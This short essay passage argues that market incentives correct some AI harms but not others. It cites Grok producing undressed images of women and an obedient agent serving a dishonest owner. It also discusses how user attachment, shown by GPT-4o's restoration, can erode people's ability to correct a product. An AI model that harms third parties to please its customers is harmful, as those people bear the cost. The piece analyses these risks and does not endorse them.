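Whether AI becomes beneficial depends on who notices harm and who bears it. The market corrects coding agents that write broken programs much sooner than it corrects chatbots that give bad personal advice. When Grok undressed women in photographs, satisfying its customers did not protect those women. None of these outcomes requires a selfish AI, so they are all compatible with Boudry and Friederich's conclusion.

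The argument is stronger for correctability, because companies want to be able to replace a product, and buyers want to be able to stop one they have paid for, at least while they are watching it.

A buyer's ability to correct an agent also doesn't let anyone else correct it. An agent that obeys its owner perfectly will help a dishonest owner too, which is close to Cowen's worry about armies.

People can also lose the ability to correct a product because users are attached to it, even if the product itself does nothing to resist. Governments took decades to reduce smoking, partly because so many people were attached to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it within a day because users protested.
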